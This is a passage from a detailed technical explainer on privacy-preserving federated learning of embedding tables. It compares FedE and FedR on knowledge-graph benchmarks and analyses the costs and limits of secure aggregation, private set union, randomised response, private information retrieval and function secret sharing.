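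Another option is to hide the average itself from the server. *Federated Neural Graph Databases* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for a shared entity table. Each client creates a table of random numbers and shares it with the other clients. The client then adds these numbers to its entity rows and uploads the result under homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The clients decrypt the average and subtract the random part.

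The server in this system never sees an entity row, but it still holds the vectors that record which entities each client has. The protection also depends on every client's honesty, because all clients can decrypt and all have everyone's random numbers. A single client colluding with the server could therefore expose every other client's table to it. Zhang and colleagues' attack assumed one colluding client, and the secret sharing in the Bonawitz protocol was designed to withstand many.

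### How good were the predictions?

Researchers test a knowledge-graph model by removing some true triples from the graph and asking the model to fill them in. Given (metformin, treats, ?), the model scores every entity as a possible answer and ranks them. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank of the true answer,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{|T|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i},$$

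where $T$ is the set of test triples. If the true answers to three questions come 1st, 4th and 20th, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. A perfect model scores 1. The measure mostly rewards answers near the top: moving an answer from 2nd to 1st place adds 0.5 to the total, and moving one from 100th to 50th adds 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues compared FedR and FedE with clients that train alone. With five clients, the MRRs for three of the scoring rules are:

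| Dataset | Scoring rule | Alone | FedE | FedR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDB14 | TransE | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.446 |
| DDB14 | RotatE | 0.419 | 0.467 | 0.448 |
| DDB14 | DistMult | 0.225 | 0.304 | 0.422 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.217 | 0.259 | 0.252 |
| FB15k-237 | RotatE | 0.242 | 0.268 | 0.251 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.167 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.066 | 0.136 | 0.086 |
| WN18RR | RotatE | 0.120 | 0.274 | 0.137 |
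| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.135 |

FedR beat training alone in every setting tested, so sharing relation rows helps. Its results against FedE were mixed. It scored higher with DistMult on DDB14 (0.422 to 0.304) but lower with RotatE on WN18RR (0.137 to 0.274), where it achieved only 11% of FedE's improvement over training alone.

The win is less useful than it looks because a federation can choose its scoring rule, and DistMult is a poor choice for FedE on DDB14. With each method's best rule in the table, FedE scores higher on all three datasets, by 0.467 to 0.448 on DDB14, 0.268 to 0.252 on FB15k-237 and 0.274 to 0.137 on WN18RR. The first two gaps are small, and a hospital might well accept them to keep its patients' rows on its own machines.

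The DistMult baselines are also in some doubt, because the earlier draft reverses the two figures for DDB14, giving 0.304 for training alone and 0.225 for FedE. FedR's 0.422 beats both baselines whichever version is right.

Zhang and colleagues call the drop in MRR from FedE to FedR with TransE and RotatE mostly minor. They count 13 of 16 comparisons on DDB14 and FB15k-237 in which the drop is within 0.03, but their table shows 12. The count also leaves out WN18RR, and a drop of 0.03 is large when the MRR is around 0.2.

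FedR's benefit grows as clients get smaller. With 20 clients and TransE, it achieves about four-fifths of FedE's improvement over training alone on DDB14 and FB15k-237, but only a third on WN18RR. A likely reason is that FedR can share how relations behave but nothing about individual entities. WN18RR has only 11 relations, so most of what clients could learn from each other concerns entities. Zhang and colleagues leave the explanation open.

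Separate experiments in *Federated Knowledge Graph Completion via Latent Embedding Sharing and Tensor Factorization* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also favour FedE over FedR on WN18RR, but by a smaller margin. With RotatE and five clients, FedE scored 0.210 and FedR 0.130. On FB15k-237 the two were nearly level, at 0.261 and 0.255. Both methods fell well short of a single client using RotatE, which scored 0.476 on WN18RR and 0.338 on FB15k-237.

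All these splits favour FedR, because all or nearly all clients hold the same relations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and write in their draft that FedE would "definitely outperform" FedR if clients had different relations. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested that case. They divided the relations of three benchmarks among three clients and trained models to answer compound questions, such as which fields German-born Nobel laureates worked in. On FB15k, the source of FB15k-237, one of their models reached an MRR of 0.226 when clients trained alone, 0.227 with FedR and 0.396 with FedE. FedR barely improved on local training, as expected when only one client holds each relation and the server has nothing to average.

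FedR's usefulness and privacy therefore both depend on many clients holding the same relation, because averaging then improves everyone's row and hides each contribution. If only one client holds the relation, averaging has neither effect.

### The 99.9% saving

Zhang and colleagues report that, on DDB14 with five clients, FedR cuts communication by 99.9% compared with FedE, averaged over their models. They calculated communication by multiplying the number of rows a client holds by the number of rounds needed to reach a target MRR.

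Most of the saving comes from the size of the table. A client there has 4,462 entities on average and 12.8 relations, so it sends 0.29% as many rows per round. Rounds account for the rest. With DistMult, FedR reached an MRR of 0.4 in 10 rounds and FedE took 45, so FedR's total is

$$\frac{12.8 \times 10}{4462.2 \times 45} \approx 0.06\%$$

of FedE's.

This calculation leaves out the cryptography. PSU has to run before training starts, and every round of secure aggregation needs keys, shares of secrets and a reply after the masked update. These messages don't get smaller when the table does. DDB14's full relation table is only about 1,800 numbers (14 rows of 128), so the overhead could be a sizeable part of what a client sends. FedE as published has no such overhead, but a fair comparison would give it the same protocols. Every FedE client would then also have to send zeros for the entities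 it doesn't hold, which would make the saving in rows even larger.

FedR's advantage in rounds may not carry over to other data. On their relation splits, Hu, Wang and colleagues found that FedR needed 1.32 times as many rounds as FedE. A client in their three-way split of FB15k-237 holds 79 relations and 13,651 entities, so even with the extra rounds FedR would send less than 1% as many rows as FedE. But FedR did no better there than clients that trained alone, which send nothing.

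## What do the two protocols cost?

FedR's 99.9% saving does not include the cryptography. That adds little overhead for a few hospitals with a small table, where secure aggregation adds only about a kilobyte of key material per client. For phones with a large embedding table, the masked update is too big to send.

### Upload size

At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, three of the tables discussed so far have these sizes. The last column assumes an upload speed of 2 MB per second, which *DisAgg* uses for a typical 5G phone.

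| Table | Rows × numbers per row | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in FB15k-237 | 237 × 128 | 121 KB | 0.06 seconds |
| One client's entities in FB15k-237 (five clients) | 13,359 × 128 | 6.8 MB | 3.4 seconds |
| Goods on Taobao | 2 billion × 18 | 144 GB | 20 hours |

(The 134 GB that Niu and colleagues give for the Taobao table is the same amount in units of $2^{30}$ bytes.)

A Taobao user with 100 goods changes 100 rows, which hold 7.2 KB of numbers. Without cryptography, the phone could send just those rows and their positions. Under secure aggregation with the full table, it has to send 144 GB, 20 million times as much, because masking makes the update dense. In the toy protocol with $R = 100$, a zero entry becomes 16, and the masks turn it into a random-looking number from 0 to 99, which takes up as much space as any other entry and can't be compressed. The phone can't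 skip the entry, because the server would then know that it was zero, and the masks that other clients share with this phone would no longer cancel.

Suimon and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 95% of the entries in a typical update are effectively zero, so masking loses most of the savings from ordinary compression. This problem is most extreme for embedding tables.

The rest of the traffic is modest. In the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client in a round of $n$ clients exchanges about $256(7n-4)$ bits of keys and shares, regardless of model size. This comes to 1 KB with five hospitals and 224 KB with 1,000 phones. The amount is negligible for the hospitals, but for the phones it is nearly twice the size of FB15k-237's relation table.

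Masked entries also have to be wider than the values they carry, because the modulus must leave room for the total. If 1,024 clients each send a 16-bit value, the sum can need 26 bits, so every client has to send 26 bits per entry. For $m$ entries of 16 bits, the traffic relative to sending the update unprotected is

$$\frac{256(7n-4) + m\lceil \log_2 R\rceil}{16\,m}.$$

With 1,024 clients and about a million entries, each client sends 1.73 times as much data under secure aggregation as it would in the clear. The wider entries account for 1.63 of this, and keys and shares for the rest. With 16,384 clients the ratio rises to 3.62, because each client exchanges keys with 16 times as many others. Increasing the number of entries to 16 million lowers it to 1.98, because the keys and shares are spread over more data.

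### Computation and dropouts

In the 2017 protocol, each client expands a seed into a full-length mask for every other client in the round, so its masking work is proportional to the number of clients times the number of entries. In a simulation with 500 clients and 100,000 entries, masking took each client 0.69 seconds. At that rate, masking the 36 billion entries of the Taobao table would take nearly three days per round.

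The server's work depends mostly on how many clients disappear. Bonawitz and colleagues measured its computing time for 100,000 entries:

| Clients that drop out | 500 clients | 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| 10% | 62 seconds | 181 seconds |
| 30% | 143 seconds | 414 seconds |

For each client that stays, the server regenerates one mask, the individual one. For each client that drops out, it has to regenerate the masks that client shared with every surviving client. If 100 of 1,000 clients drop out, the server regenerates 100 × 900 = 90,000 of these shared masks, each with 100,000 entries. If 300 drop out, it regenerates 300 × 700 = 210,000. Both the number of shared masks and the measured time rise by a factor of 2.3. In the simulation, clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their secrets and before sending their updates. The clients' computing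 time barely changes.

### Message rounds

Bonawitz and colleagues also ran the protocol between data centres in different places. With 1,000 clients, each client exchanged 1.15 MB and took 23.5 seconds to complete a round, although the simulated client needed only 1.7 seconds of computing. Much of the difference is probably network delay and waiting, because the server cannot start a step until enough clients have finished the previous one.

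Later designs were meant to reduce both the waiting and the number of partners. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare how the costs grow with the number of clients $n$, entries $m$ and committee members $c$, leaving out constant factors. They count a message to the server and its reply as two rounds. The figures are for an honest-but-curious server.

| Design | Computation per client | Computation by the server | Message rounds |
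|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz et al. (2017) | $n^2 + mn$ | $mn^2$ | 8 |
| Bell et al. (2020) | $\log^2 n + m\log n$ | $mn\log n + n\log^2 n$ | 8 |
| Flamingo (2023) | $m + n\log n$ | $mn + n\log^2 n$ | 4 for setup, then 3 |
| OPA (2024) | $m + c$ | $mn + c\log c$ | 1 by clients, 1 by the committee |

The neighbour graph of Bell and colleagues mainly reduces the overhead of having many partners. In a training round of 10,000 clients, each client would exchange about 2.2 MB of keys and shares under the 2017 protocol, compared with 67 KB by the same formula if it had 300 neighbours. The number of communication rounds stays the same, so a slow phone still delays every other client.

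Committees shorten the wait. In Fluent, clients share their secrets once and reuse the shares throughout training. Li and colleagues report that this requires at least 75% less computation and 25% less communication from ordinary clients than Flamingo and the neighbour design, but slightly more work from the server.

OPA lets each client send one message, and its server needs only 0.31 seconds for 1,000 clients. However, for 50,000 entries that message is 2.36 MB, about 12 times the size of the entries at 32 bits each. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou compare OPA with LERNA, an earlier design in which each client sends about 2 GB once, to a large permanent committee, and then 0.91 MB per round. LERNA clients send less in total only after more than 1,300 rounds.

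Willow, also a one-message design, has smaller uploads. Bell-Clark and colleagues report under 500 KB for 100,000 entries. The server spends 0.41 seconds on each client, or almost seven minutes for 1,000 clients. The 2017 protocol's server took about as long when 30% of clients dropped out, but Willow's server can process messages as they arrive.

### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

*DisAgg* reports the fastest results for very large rounds, with 100,000 clients and 100,000 entries. Its committee members, called aggregators, add up shares of the updates themselves instead of shares of keys. These are the times in seconds for one round:

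| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Communication, ordinary client | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Computation, ordinary client | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Communication, committee member | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Computation, committee member | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Computation, server | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

DisAgg's speedup over OPA is mostly on the server, and part of it comes from having committee members download more data. With a million clients and updates of a million entries, the fastest configuration would have each committee member download 12 GB per round, which takes ten minutes at 5G speed. A larger committee cuts this to 269 MB and should still be three times as fast as OPA, whose committee members download 32 MB. For updates of 1,000 entries, DisAgg was only 10% faster. *DisAgg* takes its computing times from server-grade processors and estimates communication times from assumed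 bandwidths, so real phones would be slower. DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious server, while OPA is meant to withstand a malicious one.

Other recent work reduces the load on the committee. For 1,024 clients, Garg and colleagues cut the traffic from server to committee by a factor of over 100, and the traffic back by a factor of over 300, compared with Flamingo and Willow. In *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026), a committee member can check in less than a second that the server added up 8 million contributions correctly, using a proof of under 60 KB. The server also stores only 4 bytes per client instead of Willow's 1.5 KB, which is 32 MB instead of 12 GB for 8 million clients. In *TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025), each client's communication does not depend on the number of participants, but clients need registered keys.

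None of these improvements solves the problem of large embedding tables. The updates in these tests have at most a million or so entries, while the entity table of one FB15k-237 client has 1.7 million and the Taobao table has 36 billion. OPA needed so much memory for a model with 1.1 million parameters that *DisAgg* left it out of that comparison. FB15k-237's relation table, with about 30,000 entries, is well within the range all these protocols handle.

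### The cost of private set union

Two parties can now compute a union quickly. Piske and Trieu report 0.08 seconds for lists of 16,384 items ($2^{14}$) and 2.95 seconds for lists of about a million ($2^{20}$) on a local network. The protocol in *Efficient Private Set Union from Multi-Query Oblivious Membership Transfer* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is 1.9 to 2.5 times faster still and sends up to 1.4 times less data. *Practically Efficient Linear-Time Server-Aided Private Set Union* (Yeo and Ying, 2026) reports a further speedup of several times with a helping server. FedR's lists have at most a few hundred relations, and it needs their union only once, so the time is negligible.

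The network matters much more with more parties. Dong and colleagues built a protocol from fast symmetric-key operations that takes 4.4 seconds on a local network for three parties with about a million items each, not counting work the parties can do in advance. Each party's workload grows with the square of the number of parties. Their other protocol, which uses layers of encryption and shuffling, relies on slower public-key operations, but each party's workload grows only in proportion to the number of parties, and it sends much less data. On a 50 megabit connection, it takes 47 minutes for nine parties with 262,144 items each, compared with 6.6 hours for the best earlier protocol. PULSE, by Gao and colleagues, is up to 3.57 times faster than earlier protocols with eight parties.

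Forty-seven minutes is acceptable for nine hospitals that run private set union once before training. A group of 500 phones would not need days of computing, because their lists are short. With 100 goods each, the phones hold 50,000 entries in total, compared with 2.4 million for nine hospitals with 262,144 items each.

Phones are harder to coordinate than institutions. Eight institutions form 28 pairs, but 500 phones form 124,750. In Dong and colleagues' public-key protocol, the parties also have to remove their layers of encryption one after another, so the number of message rounds grows with the number of parties. If each party has a 1% chance of dropping out, all eight institutions will finish 92% of the time, but all 500 phones will finish less than 1% of the time. Each training round also involves different phones, so the protocol would have to be run again every round.

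Niu and colleagues' Bloom filter avoids this because the clients only run secure aggregation, but they have to upload more. For 100 Taobao users with 100 goods each, the filter has 240,000 positions and the list of blocks has 100,000. At 32 bits per position, each phone sends 1.36 MB before its update. The update covers the whole union, 10,000 rows of 18 numbers, and adds 720 KB. The total is about 290 times the 7.2 KB that the phone would send without protection, but far less than 144 GB.

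### Rounding, overflow and clipping

Secure aggregation computes an exact sum of rounded numbers. Rajabi and Toorani use $2^{22}$ rounding steps and a modulus of $2^{32}$, which allows up to 1,023 clients. For a range from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.0000005, far smaller than the changes of 0.025 to 0.08 in the shop example. With a million clients and the same modulus, each client would have only about 4,096 steps of about 0.0005 each. Supporting more clients therefore requires either coarser rounding or wider entries, which use more bandwidth.

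If the total exceeds the modulus, the error is far worse than rounding. The toy protocol has room for only three clients. Suppose a fourth joins and all four send the largest value, 33, which represents a change of 0.17. The true total is 132, which decodes to 0.68. The server instead receives 32, which decodes to −0.32, so it updates the model in the wrong direction. It cannot detect the error from the number 32 alone.

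Clipping also has drawbacks. Rajabi and Toorani limit the length of the whole update. If the limit is 1, a client whose update is (3, 4), which has length 5, sends (0.6, 0.8) instead. The direction stays the same, but the client has less influence than it would without clipping. A tight limit slows learning from clients whose data differ most from the current model, while a loose one makes the rounding coarser, because the same number of steps must cover a wider range.

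In practice, rounding seems to cause little loss of accuracy. *DisAgg* reports a negligible effect with a modulus of at least $2^{32}$. It also compared secure and ordinary training on five datasets and found no loss from the cryptography, but both used the same rounding, so the comparison does not measure the effect of rounding.

In a test with 100 clients, *DisAgg* treated the slowest 10%, which were on 3G connections, as dropouts. This made training much faster but lowered accuracy after 30 rounds by about 1.5%. When the server waited for these clients instead, DisAgg was slower than OPA.

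### The checks a server gives up

A server that receives individual updates can check for broken or hostile ones, drop outliers, or take a median instead of an average. Under secure aggregation, the server has only the total. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that it can detect an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but would be unlikely to detect a client that doubles its real values.

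Suppose three clients hold the same row and the honest changes to one entry are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, which average 0.02. If the third client sends 0.17 instead, the server sees a total of 0.22 and computes an average of 0.073. The false value is within the agreed range, so a proof that every entry is in range would not catch it. Embedding tables are especially exposed to this because few clients hold each row, and if a malicious client is the only one holding a row, it chooses the new values.

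In 2017, even one proof that a client's inputs were in range would have used more resources than the rest of the protocol. More efficient proofs now exist, and Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe a version for OPA in which the server does most of the checking. Clients still have to compute the proofs, and the main reported timings for OPA and DisAgg exclude the proofs.

### Who uses them

Google has used secure aggregation in products for years. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes using it with differential privacy to train models for Google's Android keyboard. Google Research's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* describes the same combination for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select.

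Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that Google deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that its wider use was limited because devices had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Google has moved its keyboard's model training to secure server hardware, and it also uses such hardware to discover new words in over 900 languages, according to InfoQ (2025).

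Secure aggregation is now returning as a second layer of protection inside secure hardware. Gascón and Raykova present a protocol in which each phone sends a single encrypted message and small committees of phones help to decrypt only the total. Because it runs inside the secure hardware, individual data stay encrypted even if someone breaks the hardware's protection, as researchers regularly do. Google plans to use the protocol for SafetyCore, an Android service that warns users about unwanted content. The totals will measure how well the warnings work, which requires much less data than a model update.

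Private set union does not seem to have been used in production for federated training. As late as 2025, Dong and colleagues believed their code was the first correct and secure implementation for more than two parties to be tested on large sets. Rajabi and Toorani's hospital system is a simulation, and it uses secure aggregation without private set union.

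## Can a client hide its rows without sending the whole table?

A phone that trains on only 100 rows of an embedding table has to download the current version of those rows and upload the changes, and both messages can reveal which rows those are. Secure aggregation doesn't protect the download, and it protects the upload only if clients that don't hold a row also take part in the sum for that row.

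Niu and colleagues named this setting federated submodel learning, because each client trains only the part of the model it needs. In their test on 30 days of Taobao logs, that part was 1.99% of the model. Without protection, a client exchanged 0.41 MB per round with the server, compared with 20.7 MB for the whole model.

### Why so many rows have a single holder

Chance alone nearly accounts for the 86.7% single-holder share that Niu and colleagues measured in rounds of 100 clients. Suppose each client holds any given row with probability $p$ = 0.28%, independently of the others. At least one of the 100 clients then holds a given row with probability 24.5%, and exactly one does with probability 21.2%. Among the rows that someone holds, the share with a single holder is

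$$\frac{100\,p\,(1-p)^{99}}{1-(1-p)^{100}} \approx 0.87.$$

The average client in the data held 301 of 143,534 goods, or 0.21%, which would give a share of 90%. The measured share is probably a little lower because popular goods appear in many histories. With rounds of 1,000 clients, the share would fall to 18% at $p$ = 0.28%, but with the full catalogue of two billion goods, $p$ is so small that chance overlaps almost disappear.

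Since overlap protects so few rows, other clients have to join the sums to hide the rest, which is hard to do without sending a lot of data.

### Claiming rows at random

In the system of Niu and colleagues, clients provide cover only for rows that someone in the round holds. A round has five steps.

1. The clients compute the union of their lists with the Bloom-filter method, and the server sends it to all of them.
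2. For each row in the union, a client decides at random whether to claim it, with a higher probability if it really holds the row. The claimed rows are its *perturbed index set*, and the rows it holds are its *real index set*.
3. The client openly sends the server its perturbed set and downloads those rows.
4. It trains on the rows that are in both sets, the *succinct index set*.
5. It uploads an entry for every claimed row, with zeros for the rows it doesn't hold. Secure aggregation adds up each row over the clients that claimed it.

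Suppose the union is {1, 2, 4, 6, 9} and a client holds {1, 2, 4}. If it claims {2, 4, 6, 9}, it trains on rows 2 and 4, sends zeros for 6 and 9, and sends no update for row 1 in this round.

Step 1 keeps the number of claims manageable. Without it, a client choosing from a table of a billion rows and claiming a quarter of the rows it didn't hold would have to download 250 million rows. Nearly all of these would be rows that nobody in the round holds, so claiming them would provide no useful cover.

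The random claims in step 2 use randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 for embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips a coin in secret and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" 25% of the time. This ratio of 3 gives differential privacy with $\varepsilon = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The client adds the randomness before anything leaves its device, so this is *local* differential privacy, which doesn't depend on an honest server.

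One coin game protects one answer. A client that claimed row 4 in 60 rounds out of 80 almost certainly holds it. Niu and colleagues therefore have the client play the game once for each row and store the result permanently. In every round, it plays again with the stored answer in place of the truth. A patient server can eventually work out the stored answer, but that answer is itself random. With the coin probabilities in both games, a client claims a row it holds with probability

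$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%,$$

and a row it doesn't hold with probability 37.5%. One round multiplies the odds that a client holds a row by at most 1.67, and any number of rounds by at most 3.

Clients can choose other probabilities. These are the results for 100 clients per round:

| Held rows claimed | Other rows claimed | $\varepsilon$ after one round | $\varepsilon$ after unlimited rounds | Traffic per client |
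|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | ∞ | ∞ | 1.76 MB |
| 88.3% | 11.7% | 2.02 | 2.71 | 2.33 MB |
| 78.1% | 21.9% | 1.27 | 1.95 | 2.78 MB |
| 62.5% | 37.5% | 0.51 | 1.10 | 3.40 MB |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 5.57 MB |
| Whole table, secure aggregation | | 0 | 0 | 27.94 MB |

In the fifth row, every client claims the entire union, so its claims carry no information. Niu and colleagues prove that this approach is as private as secure aggregation over the whole table. This approach uses 80% less communication and 85% less computing time on the client.

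The intermediate settings are more private than their $\varepsilon$ suggests. At 11.7%, about 12 or 13 clients claim a typical row and on average one of them holds it, so a claim raises the probability that a client holds the row from about 1% to 8%. But the sum over those clients still equals the holder's exact change.

Randomised claims also reduce accuracy, because clients leave out some rows they hold. Niu and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a clicked product above an unclicked one. It was 0.615 when clients claimed 88.3% of their rows and 0.601 when they claimed 62.5%. Training on pooled data reached 0.641. Randomising saves at most about 3 MB per round compared with claiming the whole union, and the system only picks phones that are charging on unmetered Wi-Fi, so claiming the whole union seems the better choice.

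Ordinary federated learning did far worse in the same test, peaking at 0.543 and then falling, because it weights each client by all its training examples. If one client in 100 has examples of a good and every client has 300 examples in total, the good's row moves by only 1% of that client's change. Niu and colleagues instead weight each client's change to a row by the number of its examples that involve that row. A system that sends the whole table could do the same, so the difference in results has nothing to do with hiding rows.

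### What the test leaves out

Computing the union took each client 0.91 MB of traffic and 34 seconds. It took the server 4 seconds, or 38 seconds if 20% of clients dropped out. The traffic figure depends on the small test catalogue, which had only 143,534 goods, so Niu and colleagues could give every good its own position instead of using a real Bloom filter. The largest union had 32,904 goods, and a real filter for it with a false-positive rate of 0.01% needs 630,774 positions, or 2.5 MB at 32 bits each. On the full catalogue, the union would therefore take well over 1 MB. The 80% saving would grow, though, because the table grows with the catalogue and the union depends only on what the clients hold.

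Taking part repeatedly is a more serious problem. The clients compute the union from their real lists, so a client's goods are in the union of every round it joins. The server can intersect those unions. In the test data, a union covered at most 23% of the goods. If other clients' goods were random, a good the client doesn't hold would appear in all eight of eight unions with probability $0.23^8$, or about 8 in a million. After eight rounds, the server would have the client's 300 or so goods and about one wrong one. Popular goods would take longer to rule out. Secure aggregation over the whole table has the same weakness, since the server can see which sums are zero.

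Niu and colleagues suggest four remedies: letting each client join only one round per month, always grouping the same clients together, giving clients a new pseudonym each round, and having them enter a perturbed list into the union. The perturbed list would extend the protection that the stored answers give to the union, but would lose some useful rows.

### Reading from two databases

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. The client can do this by downloading the whole table, but it can transfer much less data if two operators hold copies of the table and don't collude.

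Suppose the client wants row 4 of the five-row shop table. It picks a random set of rows, say {1, 4, 5}, then asks one operator for their sum and the other for the sum of the same set without row 4. (If row 4 hadn't been in the random set, the client would have added it for the second operator.) The answers are (1.0, 1.1) and (0.4, 0.9), and their difference is row 4, (0.6, 0.2). Each operator sees a random set that would have been just as likely if the client had wanted another row.

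PIR hides which rows a client downloads, but not which rows it uploads. *Private Federated Submodel Learning via Private Set Union* (Wang and Ulukus, 2023) uses one technique for both the union and the upload, based on symmetric PIR, in which the client also learns nothing about the entries it didn't ask for. To compute the union of two hospitals' lists, hospital A writes down a 1 or a 0 for every possible item to record whether it holds that item, and hospital B retrieves only the entries for items it doesn't hold. B then has the union but doesn't know which of its own items A shares, and A doesn't know which entries B read.

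In the full system, the server consists of two databases with identical copies of the model. The databases first help the clients set up shared random numbers that are hidden from both databases. The clients use these numbers to let the server compute the union, and the databases send out the current rows in that union. After training, the clients write their changes back with a variation of the union protocol. The databases don't communicate directly, so randomly chosen clients relay messages between them. Clients can drop out or respond late without harming anyone's privacy.

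The server learns the union and the summed changes, as it does when Niu and colleagues' clients claim everything. The guarantee is stronger in that it holds against a server with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the databases share what they see. Wang and Ulukus treat both databases as parts of one server, but a promise that they never exchange data is more convincing if different organisations run them.

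### A key for one row

In both systems so far, a client may have to download rows for other clients' items. Mai and colleagues designed SecEmb so that each client downloads only the rows for its own items. SecEmb also needs two servers that don't collude, and it relies on *function secret sharing*, which splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals anything about the function on its own.

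The function here is a *point function*, which is zero everywhere except at one position:

$$f_{\alpha,\beta}(x) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x = \alpha,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To fetch row 4, the client uses $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$ and sends one key to each server. From its key, a server computes a random-looking number for every row. The two servers' numbers add up to the function. Here is an example modulo 100, with a table that has one entry per row:

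| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table entry | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Server A's number | 37 | 81 | 5 | 62 | 90 |
| Server B's number | 63 | 19 | 95 | 39 | 10 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each server multiplies its numbers by the matching table entries and adds up the products. Server A gets 770, which is 70 modulo 100, and server B gets 1,136, which is 36 modulo 100. The client adds 70 and 36 and gets 106, which is 6 modulo 100, the entry in row 4.

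A key that listed these numbers would be as long as the table, so each key starts with a random seed instead. The server expands the seed into two new seeds, one for each half of the table, and repeats this with each new seed until it has one per row. The key also contains a short correction for each level of splitting. These corrections make the two servers' seeds identical on every branch except the one that leads to row 4. One server negates its final numbers so that identical ones cancel, and a last correction makes the numbers for row 4 add up to 1.

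A key needs about 130 bits per level. Two billion rows take 31 levels, which makes roughly 500 bytes.

For the upload, the client keeps $\alpha = 4$ and sets $\beta$ to its change to the row, for example (0.025, 0.05). The branch is the same as before, so the client only has to send a new last correction, which is as long as one row. Each server evaluates all clients' keys for every row and adds up the results. The two servers then combine their totals, which gives them the sum of the changes without revealing who changed what.

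By this arithmetic, a Taobao user with 100 goods would upload about 115 KB to the two servers together. That is 16 times the 7.2 KB of actual changes, but far less than the 144 GB needed to send the whole table.

Mai and colleagues compared SecEmb with a system whose clients download the whole table and upload a secret share of the whole update to each of two servers. These are the uploads per client and round for matrix factorisation, a recommender that consists almost entirely of embeddings:

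| Dataset | Items | Whole table | SecEmb | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 1,682 | 0.86 MB | 0.17 MB | 5 times |
| MovieLens 10M | 10,681 | 5.47 MB | 0.28 MB | 19 times |
| MovieLens 25M | 62,423 | 31.96 MB | 0.51 MB | 62 times |
| Yelp | 93,386 | 47.81 MB | 0.52 MB | 91 times |

On a dataset of Amazon purchases with 9.3 million items, clients uploaded about 2,500 times less data than in the baseline. The baseline uploads the table twice, once to each server, so the reduction relative to single-server secure aggregation would be roughly half as large. The reduction is also smaller for models with many parameters outside the table. With DeepFM, which adds a neural network, clients uploaded 16 times less data on Yelp, and there was hardly any reduction on MovieLens 100K.

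The client's computing time for preparing its upload fell by a factor of up to 70, from 51 milliseconds to 0.74 on Yelp, but no user would notice the difference. The smaller upload matters more because, at 2 MB per second, sending it takes a quarter of a second instead of 24 seconds.

SecEmb shifts the work to the servers, which must scan the whole table for each row a client requests. For 100 clients with 300 rows each and a table of 3,883 films, this took about 5 seconds. At the same rate, 100 Taobao users with 100 goods each would take the servers more than nine days per round, although they could divide the work among many machines.

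The number of keys would reveal how many items a client holds, so all clients send the same number. A client with fewer items adds random ones, and a client with more leaves some out at random. Leaving items out loses data, although Mai and colleagues describe SecEmb as lossless. They set the limit at 300 for MovieLens 10M, where about a tenth of users have rated more films than that.

Either server can collude with any number of clients and still learn only the sum and those clients' own data. If the two servers collude, they can add their numbers for each key and read every client's rows and changes. Mai and colleagues suggest that a company could run one server and hire an outside provider for the other. Some systems with three or more servers tolerate collusion among all but one of them, but their keys grow with the square root of the number of rows instead of the logarithm. For Taobao,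 that square root is about 45,000.

### Keeping the sums from the server

In the designs described so far, the server ends up with the summed table. SecEA, a protocol from Tang, Zhu and colleagues' *Secure Embedding Aggregation for Federated Representation Learning* (2022), keeps the summed table only as secret shares that the clients hold. The protocol suits a few institutions with overlapping entities, such as the hospitals in FedE.

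The hospitals compute the union of their entity lists once, before training. In each round, every hospital fills in a table for the whole union, with zeros and flags as in FedR. It splits the table into shares and sends one set to each of the other hospitals through the server, encrypted so that the server cannot read them. Each hospital adds up the shares it receives, which gives it a share of the totals.

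To get the average row for asthma, a hospital sends the others a query, which is a list with a 1 at asthma and 0 everywhere else, also split into shares. Each of the others multiplies its share of the query by its shares of the totals and sends the result back through the server. The requesting hospital rebuilds the total for asthma from these answers, and nobody else learns which entity it asked for.

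The server also multiplies each answer by a random number to hide how many hospitals hold the entity. Suppose two hospitals hold asthma and their rows add up to (1.4, 0.6). If the random number is 5, the requester receives (7, 3) and a flag total of 10. Dividing (7, 3) by 10 gives the average, (0.7, 0.3). Since the arithmetic is modular and the requester doesn't know the random number, the 10 doesn't reveal that the count is 2. A hospital can still tell when it is the only holder, because the average then equals its own row.

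SecEA thus removes the averaged entity table from the server, where secure aggregation would have left it under FedE. However, it makes the strict assumption that fewer than half of the hospitals collude with one another and that the server colludes with none of them. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover Zhang and colleagues' attack on FedE, which used one colluding client. SecEA also assumes that everyone follows the protocol. If hospital A requested the row for patient 17, whom only hospital B has treated, it would receive B's exact row, and the private query would keep the others from noticing.

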